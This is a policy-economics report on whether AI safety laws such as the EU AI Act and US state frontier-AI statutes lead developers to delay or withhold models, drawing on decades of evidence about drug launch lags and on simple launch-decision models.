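# Does AI safety regulation cause frontier models to be withheld from some countries? Evidence from drug launches and AI releases

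## What it means to withhold a product, and which rules are at issue

AI safety regulations are laws that require developers to assess, disclose or reduce the risk of severe harm from their AI systems. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies develop and sell around the world. The European Union began to enforce such rules in August 2026, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own. Opponents often argue that a developer can respond to a demanding rule by selling elsewhere, which would leave people in the regulating country with an older model, a weaker one or none. Drug companies have long had the same choice in each country, and their launch dates provide sixty years of evidence about what they chose, compared with only a few years for AI.

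### Outcomes and deciders

*Delay* means that a product is released in one jurisdiction later than its first release elsewhere. *Non-release* means that a product on sale elsewhere never arrives, and *withdrawal* means that a product is removed from a market where people could already buy it. A company may also provide partial access by selling a reduced version, with a function switched off or a weaker model underneath, or by admitting only selected users. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave only a chosen group of technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities.

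A model missing from a country counts as a non-release until it arrives, and then it counts as a delay, so any tally depends on the date the count ends. A model that arrives after its successor has gone on sale elsewhere also counts as a delay, even though buyers in that country could not get it while it was the developer's best model.

Any of these outcomes can come from the developer, the receiving country's regulator, or the government of the developer's home country. *Market exit* means that the developer chooses not to release a model, or to withdraw it, rather than comply with a rule. It does not include bans by a regulator or export bans by the home government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing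 Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Europeans who lost access that day lost it because of a US government decision, so the case should not be counted as an effect of EU safety law.

### Kinds of rule

Rules that might keep a product out of a country differ in what they require. Under an *approval regime*, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged its safety and, for drugs, its efficacy. Disclosure rules are milder. The company must publish a safety framework (a document describing how it finds and reduces severe risks) and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to sell. Data protection law limits what a company may do with personal information when training or running a model. Competition law can require a large platform to open its products to rivals, which may discourage it from launching AI features built into a phone or search engine. Price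 controls limit what the seller can earn.

Only approval and disclosure rules count as safety rules here. Other rules make their effects harder to isolate, because a product entering Europe is subject to several rules at once. Massa, Grech and Scicluna, of the law firm WH Partners, point out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act whenever an AI system processes personal data. We therefore learn little about safety regulation when a developer withholds a chatbot from Europe over privacy.

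Drugs have the most developed approval regime. The United States has required drug makers to submit evidence of safety since 1938. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 added a requirement to prove efficacy in well-controlled trials. Congress passed them after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. The amendments also required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve each new drug before it could be sold. Previously, an application took effect unless the agency objected. In the EU, a company can apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose scientists assess the drug, and the European Commission then grants a licence valid in every member state. Separate national bodies decide the drug's price and whether public insurance will cover it, so the company deals with them one country at a time.

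A late drug can therefore be late for quite different reasons. Suppose a company applies first in the country that also gets the drug first. Then, for any other country:

delay = submission gap + difference in review times + difference in time from approval to launch

The *submission gap* is the time between the drug's first application to any regulator and its application to this one, and the company chooses how long it is. *Review time* runs from application to approval and depends largely on the regulator. The last term is mostly time spent bargaining over price. For an AI model, review time is zero in a jurisdiction that doesn't require approval. If the model is released late there, either the developer chose to wait or some authority issued an order.

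### The AI safety rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* roughly defines such a model as one that took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to train and can generate language, images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union before placing the model on the market.

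Stricter duties apply to models posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate its risks. It must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because this deadline depends on training compute, it can pass well before release, and notifying the Commission does not mean asking its permission.

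The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the Commission's AI Office promised to treat signatories of its Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance, as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment, so that models could reach the EU "without delay". Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The European Parliament and Council had amended the Act only weeks earlier, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the enforcement date did not change.

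The Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model (Article 92) and lets the Commission request that a provider comply, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also gives a lower cap of 1% for failures to supply information or access, but Article 101 puts those failures under the same 3% ceiling.

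Two provisions in the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), could make a developer prefer to stay out of the EU. An evaluation can extend to source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer's most closely guarded asset), with as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission may also order interim measures that keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

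That last power is the closest thing in EU law to a veto over a frontier model. But a developer can release a model unless the Commission intervenes, whereas a drugmaker must wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug.

The American state laws require less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as versions of one template. All three make large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

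| Rule | Takes effect | Main threshold | Approval before release? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI duties | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | 10²³ FLOP; stricter duties above 10²⁵ | No, but the Commission can block a model in an emergency | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million per violation |
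| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | No, but large developers must file a statement | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois goes furthest of the three. It was the first state to mandate independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model, and a developer can satisfy that with the system card it would probably publish anyway. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and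 contacts, and the provision does not make deployment depend on any official's judgment of the model, as a licensing rule would. The engrossed bill set the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

Fines of this size would hardly drive a company out of a state. A developer counts as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Leaving might not help anyway, because the Illinois definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to any third party and does not mention Illinois, though it is unclear how far a court would apply it outside the state. The stakes are orders of magnitude larger in the EU, and its rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. If safety law is causing companies to withhold frontier models anywhere, Europe is the most likely place.

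### Why drugs are the comparison

No jurisdiction described so far makes a frontier model wait for approval, but the FDA is still worth studying, partly because policymakers keep comparing AI regulation to it. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering an executive order on AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He was speaking on Fox Business, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), while government and industry were still absorbing the news about Mythos.

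Officials dropped the idea within a month. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and officials rewrote the draft to forbid mandatory licensing. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, still worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, Tech Policy Press reported. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026), but only with the developer's permission (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026).

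It is disputed whether what followed was "voluntary". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the order may in practice have created an FDA for AI. It noted that OpenAI had delayed its GPT-5.6 model after a reported White House request, and that outsiders did not know what standard a model had to meet. Cato is hostile to such vetting in general, but its point about informal pressure does not depend on that view. A company that depends on a government's goodwill may treat a request much like a rule, and a search limited to statutes would miss such requests.

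The better reason for the comparison is that the drug data are better. A drug is the same molecule everywhere, regulators record when each company applied and when they approved, and countries have tightened and loosened their rules at different times, so researchers can see what happens to launches when a rule changes. For AI, there are only a few years of releases, under rules that have barely begun to affect developers. However, the drug evidence is most relevant to a licensing regime like the one Hassett described, and less relevant to a duty to publish a safety framework. The effects of drug regulation are also hard to separate from those of price controls, which no government applies to frontier models.

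### The causal question

When a model reaches a jurisdiction late, in reduced form or never, the question is whether the developer would have released the same model there at the same time without the safety rule.

The effect of a safety rule is the gap between the actual release date and the date the model would have arrived without the rule, with everything else, including data protection law, unchanged. Observers usually see a different gap, between the release date in one place and the first release date elsewhere. Suppose a company releases a model in the United States on 1 March and in the EU on 1 May. The observed delay is 61 days. If a privacy review would have held the European release until 15 April anyway, the safety rule accounts for 16 of those days.

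The observed delay can also understate a rule's effect. Suppose EU paperwork takes two weeks and the company, preferring a single worldwide launch, moves the date for everyone from 15 February to 1 March. The EU then shows no delay relative to other countries, although the rule delayed the release by 14 days everywhere. Comparisons between countries cannot detect this kind of effect, however many releases they cover.

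Some cases have two sufficient causes. If privacy law and safety law would each have kept a model out of Europe on their own, repealing the safety law would have changed nothing, so by the test above it had no effect. That may seem lenient to the safety law, but a legislator deciding whether to repeal it needs to know what repeal would change.

The AI Act's timing also limits what one can blame on it. Its duties for general-purpose AI did not apply before August 2025, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them before August 2026. A developer that withheld a model from Europeans in 2024 may have been preparing for those duties but was not yet subject to them. The GDPR, by contrast, had applied since 2018.

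## Theory: when staying out of a market pays more than complying

A company stays out of a market when it expects entry to cost more than it brings in. A safety rule can make entry unprofitable by raising costs, making the product less attractive to customers, or delaying its launch. Economists have analyzed this decision in some detail for drugs, but work on AI regulation offers less help. For example, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play a game between users, developers and regulators, but doesn't include the possibility that a company relocates to avoid a burdensome rule.

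### The basic launch model

A simple version of the drug model comes from Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, who used it to interpret the launch dates of 642 drugs in up to 76 countries. The firm has already developed the drug, so it can't get its research spending back and ignores it. In each country it holds a patent for a fixed period, after which generic copies drive the price down to the cost of production. The firm launches in period t if

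Σ βᵏ · π · E[ωₜ₊ₖ] − σ ≥ 0, summed over k = 0, 1, …, T − t

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the baseline profit per period, which depends on the country's population, income, patent law and price controls.
- ω multiplies that profit up or down as conditions change, and E[ω] is the value the firm expects, given what it knows at time t.
- β is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later profits count for less.
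- T is the length of the patent, so T − t is the protection that remains, and k counts the periods from now until it ends.
- σ is the one-off cost of entry, which the firm can't recover.

Besides approval, Cockburn and colleagues count distribution, informing doctors and pharmacists, and getting the drug onto the national list of reimbursable drugs as entry costs. An approval regime hurts the firm in two ways, because the application adds to σ and the wait for a decision uses up part of T − t.

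If conditions never changed, the firm would launch at once or not at all, because the protected period only gets shorter. Delay comes from ω, which fluctuates but partly carries over from one period to the next. The firm waits until ω reaches a threshold. Leaving out constants for particular drugs and countries, the threshold is

ω* = σ / [π · (1 + φ + φ² + … + φᵀ⁻ᵗ)]

where φ is β multiplied by the share of ω that carries over. Doubling the entry cost doubles the threshold, and so does halving the profit. A shorter remaining life raises it too, because the sum in brackets has fewer terms. Suppose entry costs €100 million, baseline profit is €20 million a year and φ is 0.8 (all invented figures). With ten years of profit ahead, ω must reach 1.1. With three years left it must reach 2.0, and in the last year 5.

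A higher threshold lengthens the wait, and some drugs' patents expire before it ends. If ω had a 50% chance of passing a fixed threshold each year, half of all drugs would launch in the first year and nearly all within ten. With a 10% chance, about 65% would launch within ten years and the remaining 35% never would. Because the threshold actually rises every year, the share never released would be higher. Delay and non-release therefore have the same causes in this model, so a rule that delays some products should keep a few others out permanently.

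### What the basic model leaves out

The model treats each country on its own, gives no value to information that may arrive later, and has neither rivals nor bargaining. Adding these gives a longer condition for launching now:

R − σ + L > S + W + B

R is the discounted profit from the first formula, minus expected fines. L is the later profit the firm would lose to rivals by staying out. S is the net loss that entry causes in other markets, W is the value of waiting for information, and B is the value of any concession the firm might win by staying out.

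Economists have studied spillovers (S) the most, because of external reference pricing. Danzon and Epstein (2008), in *Effects of Regulation on Drug Launch and Pricing in Interdependent Markets*, have a firm launch only if its expected revenue exceeds the fixed costs of launch plus the revenue it would lose elsewhere. Maini and Pammolli (2019), in *Reference Pricing as a Deterrent to Entry*, reduce the problem to two countries and two periods. A drug sells in quantity q₁ at price p₁ in the first country and q₂ at a lower price p₂ in the second. If the firm launches in both at once, the first country notices the lower price and demands it in the second period. Delay in the cheaper country then pays if

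q₁(p₁ − p₂) > q₂p₂

Suppose the first country buys 100 doses at €10 and the second buys 50 at €6. If the firm launches early in the second country, it earns €300 there but loses €400 in the first, where the price falls to €6, so it waits. If the second country pays €8 instead, the firm earns €400 there and loses €200 in the first, so it launches in both. Maini and Pammolli estimate that firms gained about €18 million per drug on average by delaying European launches in this way.

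An AI developer can face spillovers even though no government sets the price of a frontier model based on its price in other countries. If a rule forces the developer to change the model itself, and the developer sells the same model everywhere, all its customers get the changed version. The spillover cost, S, can also be negative, as when a safety framework written for the EU also meets most of California's requirements.

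The value of waiting (W) comes from the theory of investments that a firm can't undo. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* showed that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" ignores the value of waiting. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* found that, under reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait until benefits are twice the cost. Cockburn and colleagues' first formula uses the same kind of rule, so it probably predicts launches too early when the law is changing.

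Waiting can also pay if a firm expects entry to get cheaper, for example because the regulator might publish a template or consultants might learn the compliance work. In Maini and Pammolli's version, the firm waits when entering today costs more than one period's revenue plus the entry cost it expects next period.

Entry is partly reversible for AI, which reduces W, because a developer can take a model off sale if the law turns out badly. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986) counts the option not to use an investment as part of its value. The developer would still have spent the compliance money, however, and could still be fined for what it did while the model was on sale. Evidence from drug launches also suggests that W is small, since drug firms don't seem to wait for information about markets. If they did, Cockburn and colleagues argue, a drug's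 chance of launch should rise with time since its first launch anywhere, but they found that it falls. This is only weak evidence about AI, because learning how well a drug sells differs from learning what a new law means.

Rivals reduce R, because customers who can choose between similar products pay less, and a latecomer may find too few customers left. Danzon and Epstein suggest that a late entrant in an old drug class with declining sales may not be worth launching unless it has a clear advantage. But rivals also give a developer a reason to enter, because a business that builds its software on a competitor's model may never switch back. This potential loss, L, can justify entry even when the model makes no profit in the country. If every rival stays out too, L falls to almost nothing, so one company's exit could reduce what others would lose by leaving.

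The last term, B, is the expected benefit of threatening to leave. Suppose staying out costs a developer €20 million in profit on its current model but gives it a 10% chance of a softer rule, worth €300 million over later models. The expected benefit of €30 million exceeds the lost profit, so the developer stays out of a market it could have entered profitably.

A company's threat to leave a market works only if the regulator believes it, and the regulator is hard to convince when everyone can see how much the company earns there. Any concession would also help rivals that kept selling. Drug makers have a better opportunity to bargain this way because they negotiate the price of each drug separately, but Danzon and Epstein found no evidence that they delay a launch to get a higher price in the same country. A company loses little by making a threat it never carries out, so there may be many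 more threats than exits.

B and W can overlap. If a developer stays out in the hope that parliament will amend the law, the gain from an amendment could be classed as a benefit of either bargaining or waiting, but the formula should count it only once.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model earns €10 million a month in one jurisdiction, after running costs, and a successor replaces it six months after its first release. Compliance costs €20 million and delays the launch there by two months, while the model is already on sale elsewhere. The remaining four months of sales earn €40 million, so the developer complies and gains €20 million despite launching late.

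Now suppose the developer sees a 5% risk of a €600 million fine even after complying in good faith. The expected fine of €30 million turns the €20 million gain into a €10 million loss, so the developer stays out. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Net gain with no risk of a fine (€ million) | Net gain with a 5% risk of a €600 million fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
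| None | 20 | −10 |
| Compliance finished before the first release anywhere | 40 | 10 |
| Compliance takes four months | 0 | −30 |
| Compliance costs €5 million | 35 | 5 |
| Model lasts four months | 0 | −30 |
| Model lasts twelve months | 80 | 50 |
| Model earns €15 million a month | 40 | 10 |

Each month of compliance work costs the developer €10 million in lost sales, so a regulator that halved the paperwork would help it as much as one that paid half its compliance bill. A developer that does the work during training loses no sales, and it then enters the market on the first day even with the risk of a fine. The break-even risk in the starting case is 3.3%, and few lawyers could tell a client whether its true risk was below that, at 2%, or above it, at 5%.

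The example exaggerates the danger for a developer's main product. Under the AI Act's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover, a €600 million fine implies a turnover of €20 billion. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts the EU at 15% or more of the world AI market. If this developer gets 15% of its turnover there, its EU revenue is €3 billion a year, or €250 million a month, and the €30 million expected fine is 1% of annual EU revenue. Even if only a tenth of the revenue is profit, late entry with a flagship model brings in 100 − 20 − 30 = €50 million. Exit becomes plausible for a product earning €10 million a month, which for such a company would be a sideline, perhaps an image tool or an experimental feature.

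Uncertainty about the law can also delay a launch, even when launching at once would be profitable on average. In the case without a fine, suppose that compliance will cost either €5 million or €55 million, with equal probability. A developer that starts at once must pay either way, and expects to gain 40 − 30 = €10 million. If it instead waits a month for official guidance, it has three months of sales left, worth €30 million. It then enters if the cost is €5 million, for a gain of €25 million, and otherwise stays out. Waiting gains it €12.5 million on average, which is more than it expects from starting at once, so it waits.

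If a clear law were certain to cost the developer €35 million, the developer would still gain €5 million from launching and would have no reason to wait. The clear law costs more on average than the vague one, but the AI model arrives after two months rather than after three months or never. Marginal Revolution's *How bad news can be good news* (2008) draws a similar lesson from Bernanke's investment model, in which even bad news can prompt investment by removing the reason to wait.

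Developers can also launch without complying, an option that neither formula includes. In the example, an immediate launch earns €60 million. If ignoring the rule raises the risk of the fine from 5% to 8%, the expected fine is €48 million and the developer nets €12 million, which is better than complying late or staying out. Weak enforcement therefore makes exit less likely, but it also makes the rule less effective.

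Some developers may already be taking this option. On the day enforcement of the AI Act began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a count of the training data summaries that the Act requires. A missing summary isn't necessarily a breach, since older models have another year to comply.

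The example also assumes that regulation leaves R unchanged apart from the fine. Writing about the draft Act in 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung gave two reasons why R might rise, though they were unsure how large either effect would be. Buyers often can't judge the safety of an AI system even after using it, so they may buy more if they trust the rules behind it. A single EU law can also be cheaper to follow than 27 national ones.

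### How AI models differ from drugs

Launching a model in another country costs much less than launching a drug there. Japan required clinical trials on Japanese citizens, according to Danzon and Epstein, while none of the AI safety laws described earlier requires a developer to repeat its tests on local users. A developer also doesn't need to build a factory or train a sales force to visit doctors. Siegmann and Anderljung note that digital products are expensive to develop but cheap to distribute. These differences make σ smaller, which favours entry.

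But companies may be slow to enter a market even when entry is cheap. A single approval procedure has covered every EU member state since 1995, and Maini and Pammolli point out that seeking further approvals now costs almost nothing. Drugs still reached some Eastern European countries up to three years late on average. Reference pricing explains part of this, and its absence from AI is another reason to expect fewer delays. But models need computing capacity, and a developer short of chips may serve its best-paying customers first, so countries where customers pay less would have to wait regardless of their safety laws.

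Because a model has a short life, developers have a strong reason to comply before release, but little to gain from entering a market late if they don't. A drug with a twenty-year patent has about ten years of protection left when it is approved, so a two-month delay uses up less than 2% of that time. For a model that lasts six months, the same delay uses up a third of its life. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counted 375 releases by four companies in eight years, or about one per company per month, although not every release replaces an earlier model.

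Frequent releases also spread the cost of compliance. A company needs to write a safety framework, appoint an EU representative and train its staff only once, and can then reuse most of the work for the next model. If €15 million of the €20 million in the example were one-time costs, compliance for the second model would cost €5 million and the developer would enter despite the risk of a fine. A developer that looks only at its first model could stay out of a market that would be profitable over several generations of models. A large company is less likely to make that mistake than a start-up with only enough cash for one launch.

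Serving all markets with one model can help or hurt a developer, depending on what a rule requires. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish changes by how early in development they force a company to split its product in two, which they call forking. Adding a warning label or disabling a feature happens late and costs little. For instance, after the rules on driver assistance were revised in 2018, Tesla used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule about training data applies early in development and may require training a second model. The developer can then pay for two models, sell the compliant one everywhere or leave the regulated market. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models concern documentation, testing and security, so they should rarely force an early fork. The required copyright policy might force one if it limits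 what the developer can train on.

Withholding a model also costs little. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that a company could identify EU customers by their internet addresses or app stores well enough to block them. A drug maker has less control inside the EU, where traders may legally buy a drug in a low-price country and resell it in a high-price one. An AI developer can more easily leave one jurisdiction out of a launch and add it later, so short delays should be more common.

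Fines tied to worldwide turnover encourage companies to stay out of a market, especially one that provides a small share of their sales, because the profit from entry depends on local sales while the fine grows with sales everywhere. If a country with 1% of a developer's turnover copied the AI Act's ceiling, a 5% risk of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of 15% of a year's local revenue, compared with 1% in the EU. A fine linked to local sales would not have this effect. In Europe, developers also risk fines of up to 4% of annual turnover under the GDPR and up to 10% under competition law. A developer adds these risks together, so a new safety rule could lead it to stay out even when most of the risk comes from older laws.

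AI developers also face closer rivals than drug patent holders do. This reduces the profit from entering a market but makes staying out much more costly, and for the leading chatbots the second effect is probably larger. On balance, the differences between drugs and AI suggest that flagship models will arrive on time or a few weeks late under rules like the AI Act, and that exits will mostly involve minor products, small markets and companies that earn little from local users.

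### Predictions that release data could refute

If the AI Act's safety rules keep models out of Europe, delays should increase either in August 2025, when the duties began to apply, or a year later, when fines became possible. The increase should be larger for models above 10²⁵ FLOP because they face stricter duties, though they also tend to earn more, which would offset some of the difference. If delays don't increase, either compliance must cost little compared with the profit from entry, or developers must have prepared in time.

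A second test is whether a model that reaches Europe late is also late in countries without such rules. If scarce chips caused the delay, it should be late in many of those countries too. Maini and Pammolli use a related test for drugs. If entry costs cause delay, countries that offer equal revenue should wait equally long, whether the revenue comes from many sales at a low price or a few at a high price. If spillovers or limited capacity cause it, the countries with lower prices should wait longer. They found the second pattern in Europe, and researchers could look for it in the prices and release dates of AI subscriptions.

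The theory predicts that a company will withhold minor products before flagships, and free products before paid ones. Withholding a best-selling model while releasing experimental ones would be hard to reconcile with the theory, unless the rule applied only to the best-seller or the company was withholding it as a bargaining tactic. The theory also predicts longer delays for a company's first model under a new rule than for its next few. If delays stay the same, either the compliance cost recurs with each model or companies are waiting for something other than their own paperwork.

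Delays should rarely last longer than a model's commercial life. A drug launched a decade late can still help patients, but a model released a year late competes with its own successor, so most long delays should become non-releases. Finally, if uncertainty is the main obstacle, releases should speed up after a regulator explains what a rule requires, even if the explanation is strict. If releases slow down instead, developers had been hoping for a milder rule, and the cost of complying keeps them out of the market.

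## Counts of drug launches across countries since 1962

The oldest evidence on whether approval regimes keep products out of a country comes from launch dates. Researchers list the new drugs from a given period, look up when each one went on sale or won approval in several countries, and count how often each country was first. These counts measure delay and non-release well but are poor evidence of what caused them.

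### Britain's lead over the United States

Early accounts of the *drug lag*, the later arrival of new drugs in one country than in another, mostly listed drugs that had reached other countries before the United States and left out those that had reached the United States first. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, counted both kinds for 1962–1971, the decade that began with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. He found nearly four times as many drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries but at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first.

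Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* gives the underlying figures, which cover 180 new drugs in nine therapeutic categories. By the end of 1971, 82 were on sale in both countries, including 14 that had reached both in the same year, and 98 were on sale in only one. The table shows these results alongside those of *The drug lag* (1989), which updated the comparison for 1977–1987.

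| | Britain, 1962–71 | US, 1962–71 | Britain, 1977–87 | US, 1977–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that arrived here first | 43 | 25 | 114 | 41 |
| Average lead on those drugs (years) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Drugs sold only here | 77 | 21 | 70 | 54 |

Wardell and Lasagna also counted drug-years, one for each year a drug was on sale in only one of the two countries. For 1962–1971, Britain had 376 and the United States had 127. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, and the 56th to get cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks. It got lithium for manic depression only a year after Britain, but 49 countries already had the drug by then, so comparing only two countries can understate how late a launch was.

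Britain regulated drugs in this period too. Until September 1971, companies did not have to follow the rulings of its drug safety authorities, but nearly all of them did. British regulators considered efficacy to some extent but left doctors to judge which drug worked best. Wardell's figures therefore compare a strict approval regime with a milder one and can't show how many drugs either country would have had without regulation.

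The lag also varied by type of drug. It was widest for heart, stomach, lung, diuretic and antibacterial drugs, while for cancer drugs the two countries had about the same number of exclusive products. This pattern fits better with doubts about particular kinds of drug, or with differences in what companies expected to earn from them, than with a general burden of paperwork, which would probably have slowed all of these categories.

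Launch dates don't show whether a drug was approved for all its main uses. Propranolol, a heart drug, reached the United States three years after it reached Britain, which a launch count records as a three-year lag. But the FDA at first approved it only for relatively minor uses. The agency took another five years to approve it for angina, and by 1975 still had not approved it for high blood pressure. American doctors could legally prescribe it for these conditions anyway, at some risk if a patient sued.

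Wardell and Lasagna repeated the comparison for 1972 to mid-1974. Britain was making its review more formal under a new Medicines Act, while the FDA was trying to bring its review into line with current medical practice. They reasoned that if strictness had caused the lag, the gap should shrink. The gap narrowed, and Britain's lead in antibacterial drugs disappeared, but two and a half years of launches are too few to show whether strictness caused the lag.

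The 1977–1987 figures are harder to interpret. Britain had 1.3 exclusive drugs for every one exclusive to the United States, down from 3.7, but its average lead on the drugs it got first had nearly doubled. Both changes may partly reflect late American launches. When a drug that has been sold only in Britain for ten years reaches the United States, it leaves the list of exclusive drugs and adds a ten-year lead to the average. *The drug lag* found no sign that the United States was catching up, since the overall lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–1982 and 1983–1987.

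### How the United States moved from last to first

By the 2000s the order had reversed. A 2012 paper by Downing and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared FDA, EMA and Health Canada reviews of drugs approved in 2001–2010. The FDA's median total review time was 322 days, against 366 at the EMA and 393 at Health Canada, according to *FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators*, a statement from the study's funder, Pew Charitable Trusts. Of the drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, 64% were approved first in the United States, a median of 96 days earlier.

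The FDA was faster even though it often required companies to do more work before it approved their drugs. BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada* reports that the FDA approved only 62% of these drugs after a single round of review, while the EMA approved 96%. The FDA's first round took a median of 303 days.

One reason for the reversal is that the FDA gained deadlines and the staff to meet them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to target dates. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports that the median review has stayed under a year even as the agency has missed more of those dates. Also in 1992, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve certain drugs on early evidence, such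 as a laboratory measure that should predict whether patients benefit. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas, Wouters, Sawaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that accelerated approval shortened reviews, especially for cancer drugs.

The other reason is that companies now usually apply first in the United States, where they can set their own launch price. In Downing's Canadian figures, Health Canada's median review took 71 days longer than the FDA's, but American approval came a median of 355 days earlier. A difference this large between the two medians means that companies must often have applied to Canada many months later, though subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact delay.

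None of these counts covers 1988–2000, when the reversal took place, so they can't show how much of it came from faster reviews and how much from earlier applications. They are also hard to compare with each other, because Wardell used dates of sale in two countries, while Downing and colleagues used dates of approval and replaced Britain with the whole EU. Downing's team also left out the time companies spent on the studies that the FDA required before it would consider an application, so an agency that required ten years of trials and reviewed the results in a month would rank first.

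### Delay before and after the application

Papanicolas and colleagues, in *Health Affairs*, measured the submission gap and the review time separately. They studied the 241 new drugs that the FDA or the EMA approved from 2014 to 2018, excluding vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. They searched the records of five regulators for applications and approvals up to the end of 2022, and counted only applications to these five when measuring the submission gap.

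| Regulator | Share of the 241 drugs reviewed | Median submission gap (months) | Median review time (months) | Median time from FDA approval to approval here (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 0 | 9.6 | – |
| EU | 85% | 0.6 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| Canada | 71% | 7.9 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Japan | 49% | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Australia | 63% | 18.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

The slowest regulator took 4.9 months longer to review a drug than the fastest, but the submission gaps differed by as much as 18.5 months. In Canada, the typical application arrived 7.9 months later than at the FDA, and the review took 1.8 months longer. These delays add up to 9.7 months, close to the observed lag of 9.6, and about four-fifths of that came before Health Canada received the application. Japan reviewed drugs slightly faster than the FDA, so its whole lag came from later applications.

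The Australian figures don't add up in this way. An application gap of 18.5 months and a review two months longer than the FDA's should put Australia over 20 months behind, but its approvals came only 11.9 months after the FDA's. Missing data probably explain much of the mismatch, because 71 of the 151 Australian submission dates were unavailable. When Papanicolas and colleagues estimated the missing dates, Australia's applications came out only slightly earlier. But even without the submission dates, subtracting the two months of slower review from the 11.9 leaves about ten months, so most of the delay still came before the application.

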